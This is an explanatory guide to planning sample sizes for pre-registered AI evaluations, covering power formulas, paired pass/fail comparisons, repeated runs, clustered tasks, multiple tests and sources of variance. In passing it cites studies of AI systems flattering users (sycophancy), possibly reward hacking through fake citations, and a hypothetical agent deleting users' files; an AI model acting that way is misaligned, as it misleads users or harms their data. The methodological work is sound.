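# Choosing sample sizes for pre-registered AI evaluations

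## What a pre-registered evaluation fixes in advance

An AI evaluation is a test in which an AI system attempts a set of tasks, or items, and an evaluator scores the results. In a pre-registered evaluation, the evaluator writes a plan and deposits it in a time-stamped record before seeing any of the data that will be used to test the claim. The plan states the claim, the data, the method and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. It also sets the sample size, which includes the number of items, the number of times the system will run on each and, if people take part, the number of people. Medical researchers have long registered their trials. Psychologists and economists adopted the practice after many published findings failed to replicate, and AI evaluators are only now adopting it.

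Suppose a team has two configurations, A and B, of one agent (a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor). Both configurations attempt the same tasks, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The team wants to know whether A solves more tasks than B, but a difference of less than 5 percentage points would not affect its choice. It has 100 validation tasks that it can reuse freely for development and planning, and 1,200 unopened test tasks reserved for the final comparison.

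### Why a score carries error

The team cares about the much larger set of similar tasks that users might bring, and those 1,200 tasks are only a sample from it. Another sample would have given somewhat different scores and might have put B ahead.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 paper by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two possible targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions, and its margin of error is wider because it has to account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If the evaluator doesn't specify the target, the score's margin of error is undetermined.

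Models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. NIST used results from 22 models to separate this inconsistency from the differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of reasoning problems. Penguins in a Table consists of word problems about small tables, and in Formal Fallacies the model judges whether an argument is valid. The models answered individual Penguins questions more consistently than individual Formal Fallacies questions, but the Penguins questions differed more from one another. Extra runs per question would therefore improve precision more on Formal Fallacies.

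Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. The sample size depends on the variance of whatever quantity the final test averages. In the example, that quantity is the paired difference D, which is A's score on a task minus B's score on the same task. D is +1 where only A passes, −1 where only B passes, and 0 where both pass or both fail. If the configurations mostly pass and fail together, nearly every D is 0, so the variance is small and a modest number of tasks is enough. The error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

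With a finite sample, the team can report a difference that doesn't exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). The significance level is the rate of false positives the team will accept when A and B are equally good. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a stated size. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives the conventional settings as 0.05 for the significance level and 0.80 for power. The example uses both, with a two-sided test so that the team would also notice if B were better.

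Power is defined only for a stated effect size. The team uses the smallest effect of interest, δ, which is the smallest true difference that would matter for the decision, here 5 points. A sample with 80% power to detect a 5-point difference has much less power to detect a 2-point difference, but this is acceptable because the team has already decided that 2 points would not change its choice. When the sample size is already fixed, the team can instead calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that the sample can detect with the target power.

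### What registration is for, and what it cannot do

A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the evaluator fixed, along with the data, method and decision rule, before anyone could see the outcome. An exploratory analysis searches data for patterns worth testing. Both are legitimate, but an evaluator who explores and then reports the best-looking pattern as though it had been the hypothesis all along overstates the evidence, because the stated significance level is valid for only one test and the evaluator has in effect run many.

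*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) illustrates how much the result of an experiment on language models can depend on choices that were not fixed in advance. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment. The results ranged from reverse anchoring, through no effect, to effects stronger than people typically show. Some of that spread is presumably real variation between models and questions, and Vaccaro offers it only as an illustration. But a researcher free to choose among the versions after seeing the results could have reported any of those conclusions.

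Registration takes away that freedom, or at least makes its use visible. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) registered its hypotheses and fixed its scoring and analysis code before comparing any model output with the criterion. The study generated the outputs for the confirmation set only after finishing the discovery analysis, and analysed them once. It still had to disclose regenerated outputs and a scoring defect, but readers can check the listed deviations against the plan.

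Registration gives readers a reason to ask whether a deviation from the plan affected the result, as it sometimes does. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions by language models, registered a test of whether a model's median score exceeded 0.5, using average scores per scenario and excluding empty outputs. The researchers instead ran the test on individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a score of 4. They report that under the registered rules, five of the six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08).

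Pre-registration does not make the items representative or the scoring rule sensible, and it does not give a 30-item evaluation any more statistical power. Researchers can also still try fifteen prompts and register the one that worked. Vaccaro concedes this last point and proposes that researchers be required to disclose in the registration how many prompts they piloted, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. A dishonest researcher could lie about this too, and she claims only that an auditable record makes lying riskier.

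### The contents of the plan

A sample-size calculation takes its inputs from the rest of the plan, so readers can learn little from the number of items alone. The team also has to record the decisions that supply those inputs.

| Decision | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A and B solve different shares of tasks of this kind; the team expects A to lead |
| Unit of analysis | The task |
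| Systems and versions | Exact model identifiers, prompts, tools and token budgets for A and B |
| Scoring rule | Pass or fail, with the same checker for both |
| Exclusions | One rule for crashes, refusals and timeouts, the same for both |
| Test | Two-sided test on the paired differences, significance level 0.05 |
| Effect and power | δ = 5 percentage points, power 0.80 |
| Variance and its source | Still blank |
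| Number of items and runs | Still blank; at most 1,200 test tasks |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after the last planned task |

Several of these seemingly administrative details determine the sample size. One is the unit of analysis. If the team ran each configuration five times on every test task and counted 6,000 separate observations, it would overstate its evidence, because five attempts at one task share that task's difficulty. Model versions also matter. Providers may update a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro asks for exact identifiers and, for models reached through a provider's interface, the date of access. An update halfway through the run would leave the team averaging over two different systems.

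The effect size is the easiest part of the plan to get wrong. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), an experiment on cooperation in groups, was registered with a plan to derive the sample size from the effects in a small pilot. Those effects were close to zero, so the calculation required an unrealistically large sample. The researchers dropped it, aimed instead to detect deviations large enough to matter, and finished with 236 complete group interactions. They named a smallest effect of interest for one analysis (5 tokens, or 5% of each player's endowment), but that analysis was not in the registration. If the original plan had used the 5 tokens, the pilot results could not have disrupted it.

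### Why the number of items belongs there too

Suppose the team doesn't fix the number of test tasks in advance. Instead, it runs 50 at a time, checks for significance after each batch, and stops if the result is significant. Even if A and B are equally good, the measured difference between them fluctuates as results come in, and each check is another chance for it to be significant by chance. The team's false-positive rate is therefore higher than the 0.05 it reports.

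Stopping because the budget ran out causes a different problem, since the sample may be too small to make a null result informative. Suppose the team runs 40 tasks and finds no significant difference. A 5-point difference on 40 tasks is only two tasks, which chance can easily create or erase. The result is consistent with A and B being equal, but also with A being better by well over 5 points. A null result is strong evidence against a difference of δ only if the sample size was chosen to give enough power to detect δ.

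AI evaluations make these old problems worse. An evaluator can often produce a full set of outputs in minutes, without recruiting participants or being observed, so it is easy to look at results privately before registering. In 2023, Horton, Filippas and Manning doubted that registration brings much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make it easy to search for a result. Her reply seems right for a fixed set of items, because although anyone can repeat the experiment cheaply, a repeat on the same items is subject to the same luck in their selection.

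Fresh test items are scarce because good ones take expert labour, whereas a psychologist who needs more participants can usually recruit them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with NIST, has 600 questions, which experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. If the example calls for more than 1,200 tasks, the team must write new ones or accept a larger minimum detectable effect.

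Many test sets are also public, so a model may have seen the items in training, and pre-registration can't rule that out. NIST has responded with a programme that tests models on sequestered data, as MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026. Sequestering a test set keeps earlier exposure to the items from inflating scores, but the set's size still limits what differences anyone can detect with it.

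### What current guidance asks for

Official advice on this is recent and mostly general. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) released a draft on automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until 31 March. The draft is intended for voluntary use and covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyze and report results.

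The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network advises evaluators to use power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of items, and to balance power against cost. It sets no target power and does not say where to get the variance. In the glossary, it calls pre-registration best practice and describes a demanding version in which evaluators document, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of results before they start to onboard the model. The document does not cover evaluations of agents, although the network expects the practices to carry over to many of them.

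More detail comes from Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations. They reviewed 52 papers, extracted 730 recommendations and condensed them into a checklist. It separates two registrations: one of the design, before anyone builds the evaluation, and one of the protocol, before anyone runs it. The pre-run items ask evaluators to

- register or otherwise publicly commit to hypotheses, methods and decision criteria, including which deviations they will allow;
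- verify that the items, scoring code and metrics are ready and match the plan;
- record the performance they expect, relative to a baseline.

Under a separate item on statistics, evaluators should justify the sample size with a power analysis or in another way, including the number of runs, the detectable effect and the reason for the significance level. They should also explain how they handled multiple comparisons and optional stopping, which means halting when the results look good.

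This comes closer than the official documents to what the team in the example needs, but it is still a proposal. Reuel and colleagues drew up the items for a Delphi process, a structured series of expert consultations, which has not yet produced a consensus. They also left pre-run commitments to linked pre-registration systems instead of including them in the cards, because they thought evaluators would not fill in fields for things that leave no published trace. Their worry about adoption has some basis. When they compared public documentation with their own fields, the median benchmark had 10.7% of them filled. To learn whether anyone chose the sample size beforehand, a reader will have to look for a registration, and many evaluations have none.

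## Calculating the number of test items

The team's plan still lacks the variance and the number of items. The team can calculate the number of items from the variance with a short formula as soon as it has even a provisional variance.

### The formula

After running both configurations on n tasks, the team averages the n paired differences. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of that average (its typical distance from the true difference) is √(Var(D)/n). At a two-sided significance level of 0.05, the result is significant if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If A and B are equally good, this happens by chance in 5% of evaluations.

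Now suppose A really is better by δ. The averages the team might get then centre on δ, and half of them fall below it. If δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would miss the difference half the time. For 80% power, δ has to sit another 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(Var(D)/n)

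Solving for n, and writing z for the two constants, gives

n = (z for the significance level + z for power)² × Var(D) / δ²

With the conventional settings, the squared bracket is about 7.85. A stricter significance level or higher power makes it larger. For example, raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and increases the sample by about a third. The number of tasks is proportional to the variance and inversely proportional to the square of δ, so halving δ quadruples the sample. If the number of tasks is fixed, the first equation gives the minimum detectable effect.

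### Pass/fail scores

With pass/fail scores, the variance reduces to one unknown. D² is 1 on every task that exactly one configuration passes and 0 on all the others, so the average of D² is the discordance rate d. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. If the true difference is δ, then

Var(D) = d − δ²

The team does not know d yet, so it uses 0.20 as a placeholder, which it will replace under a rule written into the plan. A 5-point lead with d = 0.20 would mean that A alone passes 12.5% of tasks and B alone passes 7.5%. The variance is 0.20 − 0.0025 = 0.1975, so n = 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025 = 620.15, which rounds up to 621 tasks.

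The team could not have worked this out from the pass rates alone. If A passes 60% of tasks and B passes 55%, they could disagree on as few as 5% of tasks or as many as 85%. Pairing helps because in practice two versions of an agent tend to fail on the same hard tasks. If the team gave A and B separate sets of tasks, the comparison would include the full sampling variation in both pass rates, and each configuration would need 1,531 tasks at these pass rates.

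### Repeated runs

Var(D) combines differences between tasks with inconsistency from run to run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, separates them:

n = (z for the significance level + z for power)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across items of the gap between the two systems' long-run average scores. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the run-to-run variances of each system on the same item, averaged over items, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item. With one run each, the middle bracket equals Var(D). Extra runs shrink the σ terms but do not change ω². To use this version, the team needs earlier data with several runs per item.

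In Miller's first example, with no run-to-run variance and an ω² of 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items. He concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. His second example has only 198 items, with a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model. Going from one run per item to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5 (13.3 and 7.6 with less rounding). Even unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because more runs don't reduce ω².

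Both examples contain a small error. Miller derives the 1/9 by assuming that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but those assumptions give 1/12. The formula is unaffected, but with 1/12 the first example would need 727 items.

The team could use fewer tasks by running each one several times, but this would take more computing time. Suppose that 0.10 of its 0.1975 variance comes from differences between runs. Five runs per task would cut that part to 0.02, so the team would need 369 tasks instead of 621, but 3,690 attempts instead of 1,242. This is worthwhile if tasks take experts days to write, but not if each attempt costs more than a new task.

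If a model answers in a single token (the unit of text it generates) without reasoning first, an evaluator can eliminate run-to-run variance by scoring each question with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, to remove this variance. In his true/false example, a temperature of zero makes the model always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature, so the evaluator gains nothing, and extra runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature also changes the model's behavior, which matters if users will run it at the normal temperature.

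### Pairing and the calculators

Most power calculators were built for two independent groups, and it is easy to make mistakes when adapting their output to paired data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes one mistaken shortcut, which is to multiply the calculator's sample size for one group by one minus the correlation between the two models' scores. For models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the correct sample size is 1,028 items, but the shortcut gives 515 because it adjusts the variance of one model's score, while the variance of the difference depends on both.

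According to Kotawala, a formula in Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G*Power and the R package pwr lead users into this error by giving 736 as the size of one group. The claim about G*Power is doubtful. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used G*Power to plan a comparison of chatbots' flattery through developer and consumer interfaces. For 50% against 57%, it gave them 796 observations per condition, but on Kotawala's account it should have given about 398. The shortcut's arithmetic is still correct, and a team that works directly from Var(D) does not need to know what its calculator returns.

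Kotawala also mistakenly describes Miller's formula as unpaired. Miller states that the formula assumes a paired analysis, and his ω² subtracts the covariance between the two models. Kotawala does correctly find that pairing reduces the number of items needed. Across 40 comparisons of real models, an unpaired calculation needs a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one.

### Related tasks

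So far each task has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the team's tasks come in families of four, each made by varying one original. If A beats B on one member of a family, it is more likely to beat B on the others, so four related tasks tell the team less than four unrelated ones. The design effect gives the necessary increase:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the family size and r is the correlation of D within a family. With m = 4 and r = 0.2, it is 1.6, and the need rises from 621 tasks to about 994. Since families come whole, the team would plan for 249 of them, or 996 tasks.

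| Discordance rate d | Independent tasks needed | Tasks needed in families of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 307 | 492 |
| 0.20 | 621 | 994 |
| 0.30 | 935 | 1,496 |
| 0.40 | 1,248 | 1,997 |

With families of four, the 1,200 test tasks are enough as long as d stays below about 0.24, so the placeholder of 0.20 leaves little room for error. If d is 0.20, using all 1,200 tasks would lower the minimum detectable effect to 4.6 points.

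Real benchmarks can be much more clustered than this. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which corresponds to a design effect of about 9. That figure is for a single model's score. A paired comparison cancels out some of the difficulty shared by questions on the same passage, so the team has to use the correlation of D, not the correlation of the raw scores.

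Large clusters can greatly increase the number of questions needed even when the correlation within them is small. Kotawala examined the top ten models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and calls a pair of models unresolved if the test has fewer questions than the formula requires for the gap observed between them. Kotawala found four of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models unresolved when treating questions as independent, and six when treating subjects as clusters. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation within subjects was only 0.036. But a subject averages 859 questions, so the design effect was 31.5 and the number of questions required rose from about 430 to 13,621.

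The number of unresolved pairs also depended on how Kotawala defined a cluster. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. The plan should therefore name the clusters and justify treating them as a sample. Clustering by subject makes sense if the 14 subjects represent many others, but less sense if the claim is only about those 14.

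### Where δ should come from

The team has to base its δ of 5 points on the decision it will make. It can ask how much money and disruption a switch to A would involve, and how many more tasks A would have to solve to justify that. It can also ask what difference users would notice. Neither question requires any data on how A and B compare.

Calculating the number of items from the difference seen in a pilot can be risky. Pan and Pan (2026) did this in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, and the outcome is known. They studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, and measured how much the faithfulness score changes if evaluators keep only the items the model got right. In pilots of 100 items, the score changed by 8.8 points for GLM-5.3 and 3.8 points for deepseek-v4-flash. From these results, they projected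 that 80% power would require about 400 items for GLM-5.3 and 1,800 for deepseek-v4-flash.

The larger runs did not follow the projections. GLM-5.3 showed a gap of 7.4 points on 1,000 items (p < 0.0001). The deepseek-v4-flash run had only 300 items, a sixth of the projected number. If the true gap were the pilot's 3.8 points, a run of that size would have roughly a one-in-five chance of reaching significance. It found a gap of 6.0 points (p = 0.046), with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 11.8 points, so the true gap could still be 3.8 points or twice that.

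A pilot of 100 items can't settle such a question. Pan and Pan's pilot interval for GLM-5.3 ran from −1.5 to 19.1 points. If they had planned for a gap of 19.1 points, they would have needed about 85 items, but the required number grows without limit as the assumed gap approaches zero. These errors don't cancel out in practice. A team is more likely to go ahead after a pilot that happened to look good, and its confirmatory test will then be too small. A pilot that happened to look bad leads to an impossible sample size, as in the cooperation experiment where the researchers abandoned their registered calculation.

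The same difficulty arises when reading leaderboards. Kotawala compared five open-weight models on four benchmarks and found 11 of 40 comparisons unresolved. Every gap of 2 points or less was unresolved, and every gap above 5 points was resolved. But the formula for the required number of questions uses the observed gap as δ. On one benchmark, two models differed by a single question out of 1,267, and the formula gave a requirement of 2.4 million questions. A test that large isn't worth building, because nobody has a reason to care about so small a difference.

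Models in an unresolved pair may still differ, and the difference may even be statistically significant. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The usual paired test gave p = 0.049, but the benchmark had only half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, the measure is only another way of reading the p-value.

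Even when δ is well chosen, a significant result does not show that the true difference is at least δ. With 621 tasks, an observed difference of about 3.5 points is already significant, which would show that A is better than B but not that A is better by 5 points. If the team needs to claim a lead of at least 5 points, it has to test against a difference of 5 points instead of zero and plan for a true difference larger than 5. For a true lead of 10 points and the same d, this would take 597 independent tasks.

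### Several hypotheses

A plan with several confirmatory tests must control their combined false-positive rate. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The same formula then gives the sample size at this smaller level. Suppose the team adds a third configuration and tests all three pairs. The level for each test falls to about 0.017, and the requirement at d = 0.20 rises from 621 tasks to 828. With families of four tasks, it rises to about 1,325, which is more than the team has. Kotawala calculates that 40 tests require 2.11 times as many items as one test. Holm's method applies the strictest level only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others, so it never needs more items than Bonferroni.

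The correction has to cover every comparison the team makes, including those it doesn't report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After a Holm correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so could not pair the models' answers question by question. A paired analysis might find fewer non-significant gaps.

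Researchers sometimes correct the significance level for multiple tests in their analysis but not in their sample size calculation. Klem and Peters corrected for 12 tests in one family and four in another, but used the uncorrected level of 0.05 to calculate that they needed 796 observations. Dividing the level by 12 raises that number to about 1,390. They collected responses to 1,000 prompts per benchmark. Both interfaces received the same prompts, so pairing probably made up some of the shortfall. Many of the effects they found were also large.

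The team can avoid the correction for multiple comparisons by naming A against B as its one confirmatory comparison and labelling the others exploratory. A claim that A beats B on all of several measures also needs no correction, since every test must succeed, but this requirement lowers the power. Three independent tests with 80% power each will all succeed only 51% of the time.

### Simulation for complex designs

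The formula covers an average of differences, with a simple adjustment for clusters, but many analyses are more complicated. Klem and Peters fitted a regression that allowed for several responses to the same prompt, but their calculation assumed independent observations. They describe the calculation as only an approximate benchmark.

Simulation can calculate the number of items needed for the planned analysis. The evaluator writes a program that generates a few thousand artificial datasets with a true difference of δ and the expected disagreement, clusters, repeated runs and missing outputs. The program analyses each dataset exactly as the plan prescribes, and the share of significant results is the estimated power. If it is below 80%, the evaluator adds items and runs the program again. Running it with a true difference of zero also checks the false-positive rate.

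For simple paired designs, simulation mostly confirms the formula. Kotawala drew repeated samples from real leaderboard data for three pairs of models. At the calculated size, the planned test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of samples. With a fifth fewer items, it did so in about 70%. The choice of test made a small difference. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail data, uses only the items on which the models disagree. In artificial data designed for 80% power, its usual version had a median power of 79%, and its exact version, which avoids the normal approximation, had 76%. A team that plans to report the exact version should simulate that version and add a few items.

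Several packages now calculate sample sizes for evaluations. Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026), in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, introduce sk-power, a Python library that simulates evaluations and estimates minimum detectable effects. The evalci library offers a closed-form formula for two proportions and a simulation in which both models can find the same items easy or hard. Chandrahas calls the setting that controls this overlap a simplification and its results indicative. Researchers must still supply the inputs to these tools. Card and colleagues had already shown in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that many standard test sets for language processing were too small to reliably detect the effects that papers claimed.

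### Planning for the width of an interval

Sometimes there is no particular difference to detect. A team may want to publish how far apart A and B are, to within 3 points either way, and leave the decision to others. It can then plan for the half-width w of the 95% confidence interval:

n = 1.96² × Var(D) / w²

The formula no longer includes power, and δ matters only through its small effect on the variance. The team can set Var(D) = d, its largest value for a given d. With d = 0.20, an interval of ±3 points needs 854 independent tasks and one of ±5 points needs 308.

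A sample of 308 tasks would be too small for the original goal, because the team would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. The interval excludes zero only when the observed difference is above 5 points, and half the time it would be below that. The originally planned 621 tasks give an interval of about ±3.5 points.

The width of an interval is easier to predict than the effect because it depends on the variance alone. In Pan and Pan's pilot for GLM-5.3, the interval was 20.6 points wide. With ten times the items, the width should shrink by a factor of the square root of ten, to 6.5 points. The interval from the 1,000-item run was 6.1 points wide.

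### Showing that a failure is rare

Safety claims often set an upper limit on one system's failure rate. Suppose the team wants to show that A deletes a user's files in fewer than 1% of tasks, and plans to accept the claim only if A never does so in the test. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no deletions in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. At a higher rate, it would be smaller. The smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05 is 299, so 299 trials without a deletion support the claim at 95% confidence.

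The failure rate determines the variance of a pass/fail outcome, so there is no separate variance to estimate. For other limits, the number of trials needed is approximately 3 divided by the limit, or about 300 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

Requiring 299 trials without a failure protects against accepting a bad system but does little to ensure that a good one passes. If A's true failure rate is 0.5%, well within the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, its true rate has to be about 0.075%. A plan that allows one failure makes a good system more likely to pass but needs 473 trials. The team has to choose between these rules beforehand. If it extends a 299-trial test to 473 after seeing a failure, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

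The trials must also be independent. When Pan and Pan checked whether some logic problems were too easy, the model deepseek-v4-flash answered ten out of ten correctly, which supports an accuracy of at least 74.1%. Another model, glm-5.2, also got all ten right, but its calls covered as few as eight distinct problems, so Pan and Pan counted only eight trials and lowered the bound to 68.8%. By the same reasoning, 299 runs spread over 30 tasks would measure performance on those 30 tasks much better than performance on the tasks users will bring.

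## Which data should supply the variance

The sample sizes calculated so far depend on a guess that A and B will disagree on 20% of tasks. If the variance were twice as large, a test with the planned 621 tasks would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

The variance in the formula is that of the paired difference D under the budgets and scoring rule of the final test. Data on other systems, tasks or conditions can supply an estimate only if D has about the same variance in those data. The table lists possible sources from best to worst match, with the number of independent tasks the team would plan for using each.

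| Source of the variance | What the team has to assume | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in which A and B disagree on 20 of 100 validation tasks | Test tasks resemble validation tasks | 621 |
| Task-by-task records of other systems | A and B agree about as often as other pairs | 754 |
| Published standard deviations, one per system | A's and B's results are unrelated | 1,531 |
| Upper bound, given pass rates of 60% and 55% | Nothing about how often they agree | 2,661 |
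| Conventional "medium" effect | The true difference is about 20 points | 32 |

### Matching the planned test

The token budget can create or remove variance. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran four preregistered studies of harnesses, meaning the prompts, budgets, retry rules and answer parsers around a model. One test had 3,942 multiple-choice questions about people's age and survival, based on medical data. With a limit of 64 tokens, the model Qwen3-14B never reached an answer, so its score and variance were both zero. With its reasoning mode off and a limit of 1,500 tokens, it got 20.3% right, for a variance of 0.16. A prompt written by an automatic search raised its score to 54.0% and the variance to 0.25.

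The scoring method also matters. Xu and Chen's scorer counted unreadable answers as wrong, and when they applied a stricter scorer to their second study, one of 13 verdicts reversed. A pilot scored by hand is therefore a poor guide to a test that a program will score.

The pilot items also have to come from the same pool as the test items. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a study of models that tidy up code reconstructed from compiled programs, used the variance of five registered items to project the power of a larger sample. For one group, it projected that 12 items could detect a difference of 0.065. The added items varied more than the first five, and the 12 could detect only differences of 0.133 or more, which implies about four times the expected variance. Using every available item lowered that threshold to 0.071, still worse than the projection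 for 12.

The power calculation must use the same units as the study itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) registered 97.5% power for one of its tests, based on 23 model checkpoints (saved versions of models). The study used only 12, which gave 73.0% power, or 54.0% at the strictest level of its correction for multiple tests. An amendment had registered the list of 12, but nobody had updated the power calculation.

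### A pilot with the systems to be tested

The best source is a pilot in which the team runs A and B on the 100 validation tasks exactly as it will run them on the test tasks. The team then estimates d as the share of validation tasks that only A or only B passes.

A pilot can still give a poor estimate of the variance. If developers have tuned A's prompts on the validation tasks, A may pass more of those tasks than new ones, and it may disagree with B more or less often. The estimate is also uncertain. For normally distributed outcomes, *Sample size planning for pilot studies* (2021) suggests that even a pilot of 25 leaves a 10% chance that the main study will have less than 60% power.

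Sometimes a pilot is impossible because the systems don't exist yet. Xu and Chen did not plan power for their comparisons with automatically written prompts, because nobody could know how the model would answer those prompts until the search had produced them.

### Estimating the parts separately

One run per task gives the total variance, which is enough to plan a test that also uses one run per task. A team considering repeated runs has to separate the variance between tasks from the variance between runs, and two runs of each configuration on every validation task are enough to do so. The chance that two runs of A on the same task have different outcomes is twice A's run-to-run variance on that task, so σ_A² is half the share of tasks on which A's two runs differ.

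Suppose that two runs of A give different results on 10 of the 100 tasks, and that the same is true of B. Each then has a run-to-run variance of 0.05. Subtracting both from the total of 0.1975 leaves 0.0975 for ω², the part that extra runs cannot reduce. This is the split assumed in the earlier example with five runs per task.

The variance of the averaged differences, taken after averaging the runs on each task, overestimates ω² because averages of a few runs still contain run-to-run noise. Subtracting that noise, which is the combined run-to-run variance divided by the number of runs, corrects the estimate. Without this correction, two runs would give 0.1475, which is about 50% too high, and using more tasks would not reduce the error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested the uncorrected method on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five runs per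 question. The estimate had a typical error of 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

The runs also have to be independent. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, points out that custom research software may store a model's reply and return it for later identical requests. The run-to-run variance would then appear to be zero. Lin also warns against assuming that a temperature of zero makes a model's outputs identical, because rounding in the hardware and unannounced model updates can still change them.

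If people or another model grade the answers, the team can have the same outputs graded twice. The grader's variance is half the share of outputs whose pass/fail grade changes. The run-to-run estimate already includes this variance, because each new run receives a new grade. Measuring it separately shows whether grading each output several times would be cheaper than running the agent again. If there are several graders, the same person should mark both A's and B's answers to a task, so that a strict grader affects both.

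For related tasks, the team needs the design effect. The 100 validation tasks would form 25 families of four, and the team can average D within each family. If tasks in the same family were no more alike than tasks across the whole set, the variance of these averages would be a quarter of Var(D), or about 0.049. If the variance is actually 0.079, the design effect is 0.079 / 0.049, or 1.6. With only 25 families, this is a rough estimate.

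The team should not borrow the design effect from another benchmark, because it varies widely between benchmarks. Miller found that clustering multiplied a model's standard error by 3.05 on DROP, by 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test. Given the average cluster sizes, these figures imply within-cluster correlations of roughly 0.54, 0.28 and 0.1, respectively.

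Training is another source of variance if the claim is about a training method instead of a finished system. Changing the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training, produces a different model that may be better or worse on all tasks at once, so adding tasks doesn't average this out. Suppose A and B were training methods and a method's true score had a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. With one trained model per method, the power of the 621-task test would fall from 80% to about 60%, and the team would have to train more models to restore it. Wang compared models that differed only in their seed. On one benchmark, more of the differences were significant than expected by chance, but on HellaSwag fewer were.

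### Records from earlier evaluations

Some benchmark operators publish every system's result on every item, so the team can count how often existing systems disagree. Wang did this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance was predictable on most benchmarks. If two models have similar accuracy p, the variance of their paired difference is about p(1 − p). This is half the variance of the difference between two independent sets of results, which fits Kotawala's median ratio of 2.15 between unpaired and paired sample sizes.

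Wang's explanation is that similar models have nearly the same chance of success on any given question, and that this chance is usually close to 0 or 1. If this were exactly true, most disagreement between models would come from run-to-run inconsistency, and A would disagree with a second run of itself about as often as with B. But the rule also held in some cases where differences between questions made up the larger part of the variance. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 changed which part was larger but left the total about the same. The team can therefore borrow a total variance more safely than its parts.

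At a pass rate of 60%, the rule gives a variance of 0.24 and a requirement of 754 independent tasks. If the tasks come in families of four, the requirement rises to 1,208, slightly more than the team has. Using the placeholder of 0.20 therefore means assuming that A and B agree a little more than most pairs do. This is plausible for two configurations of one agent, but only if the agent is fairly consistent from run to run.

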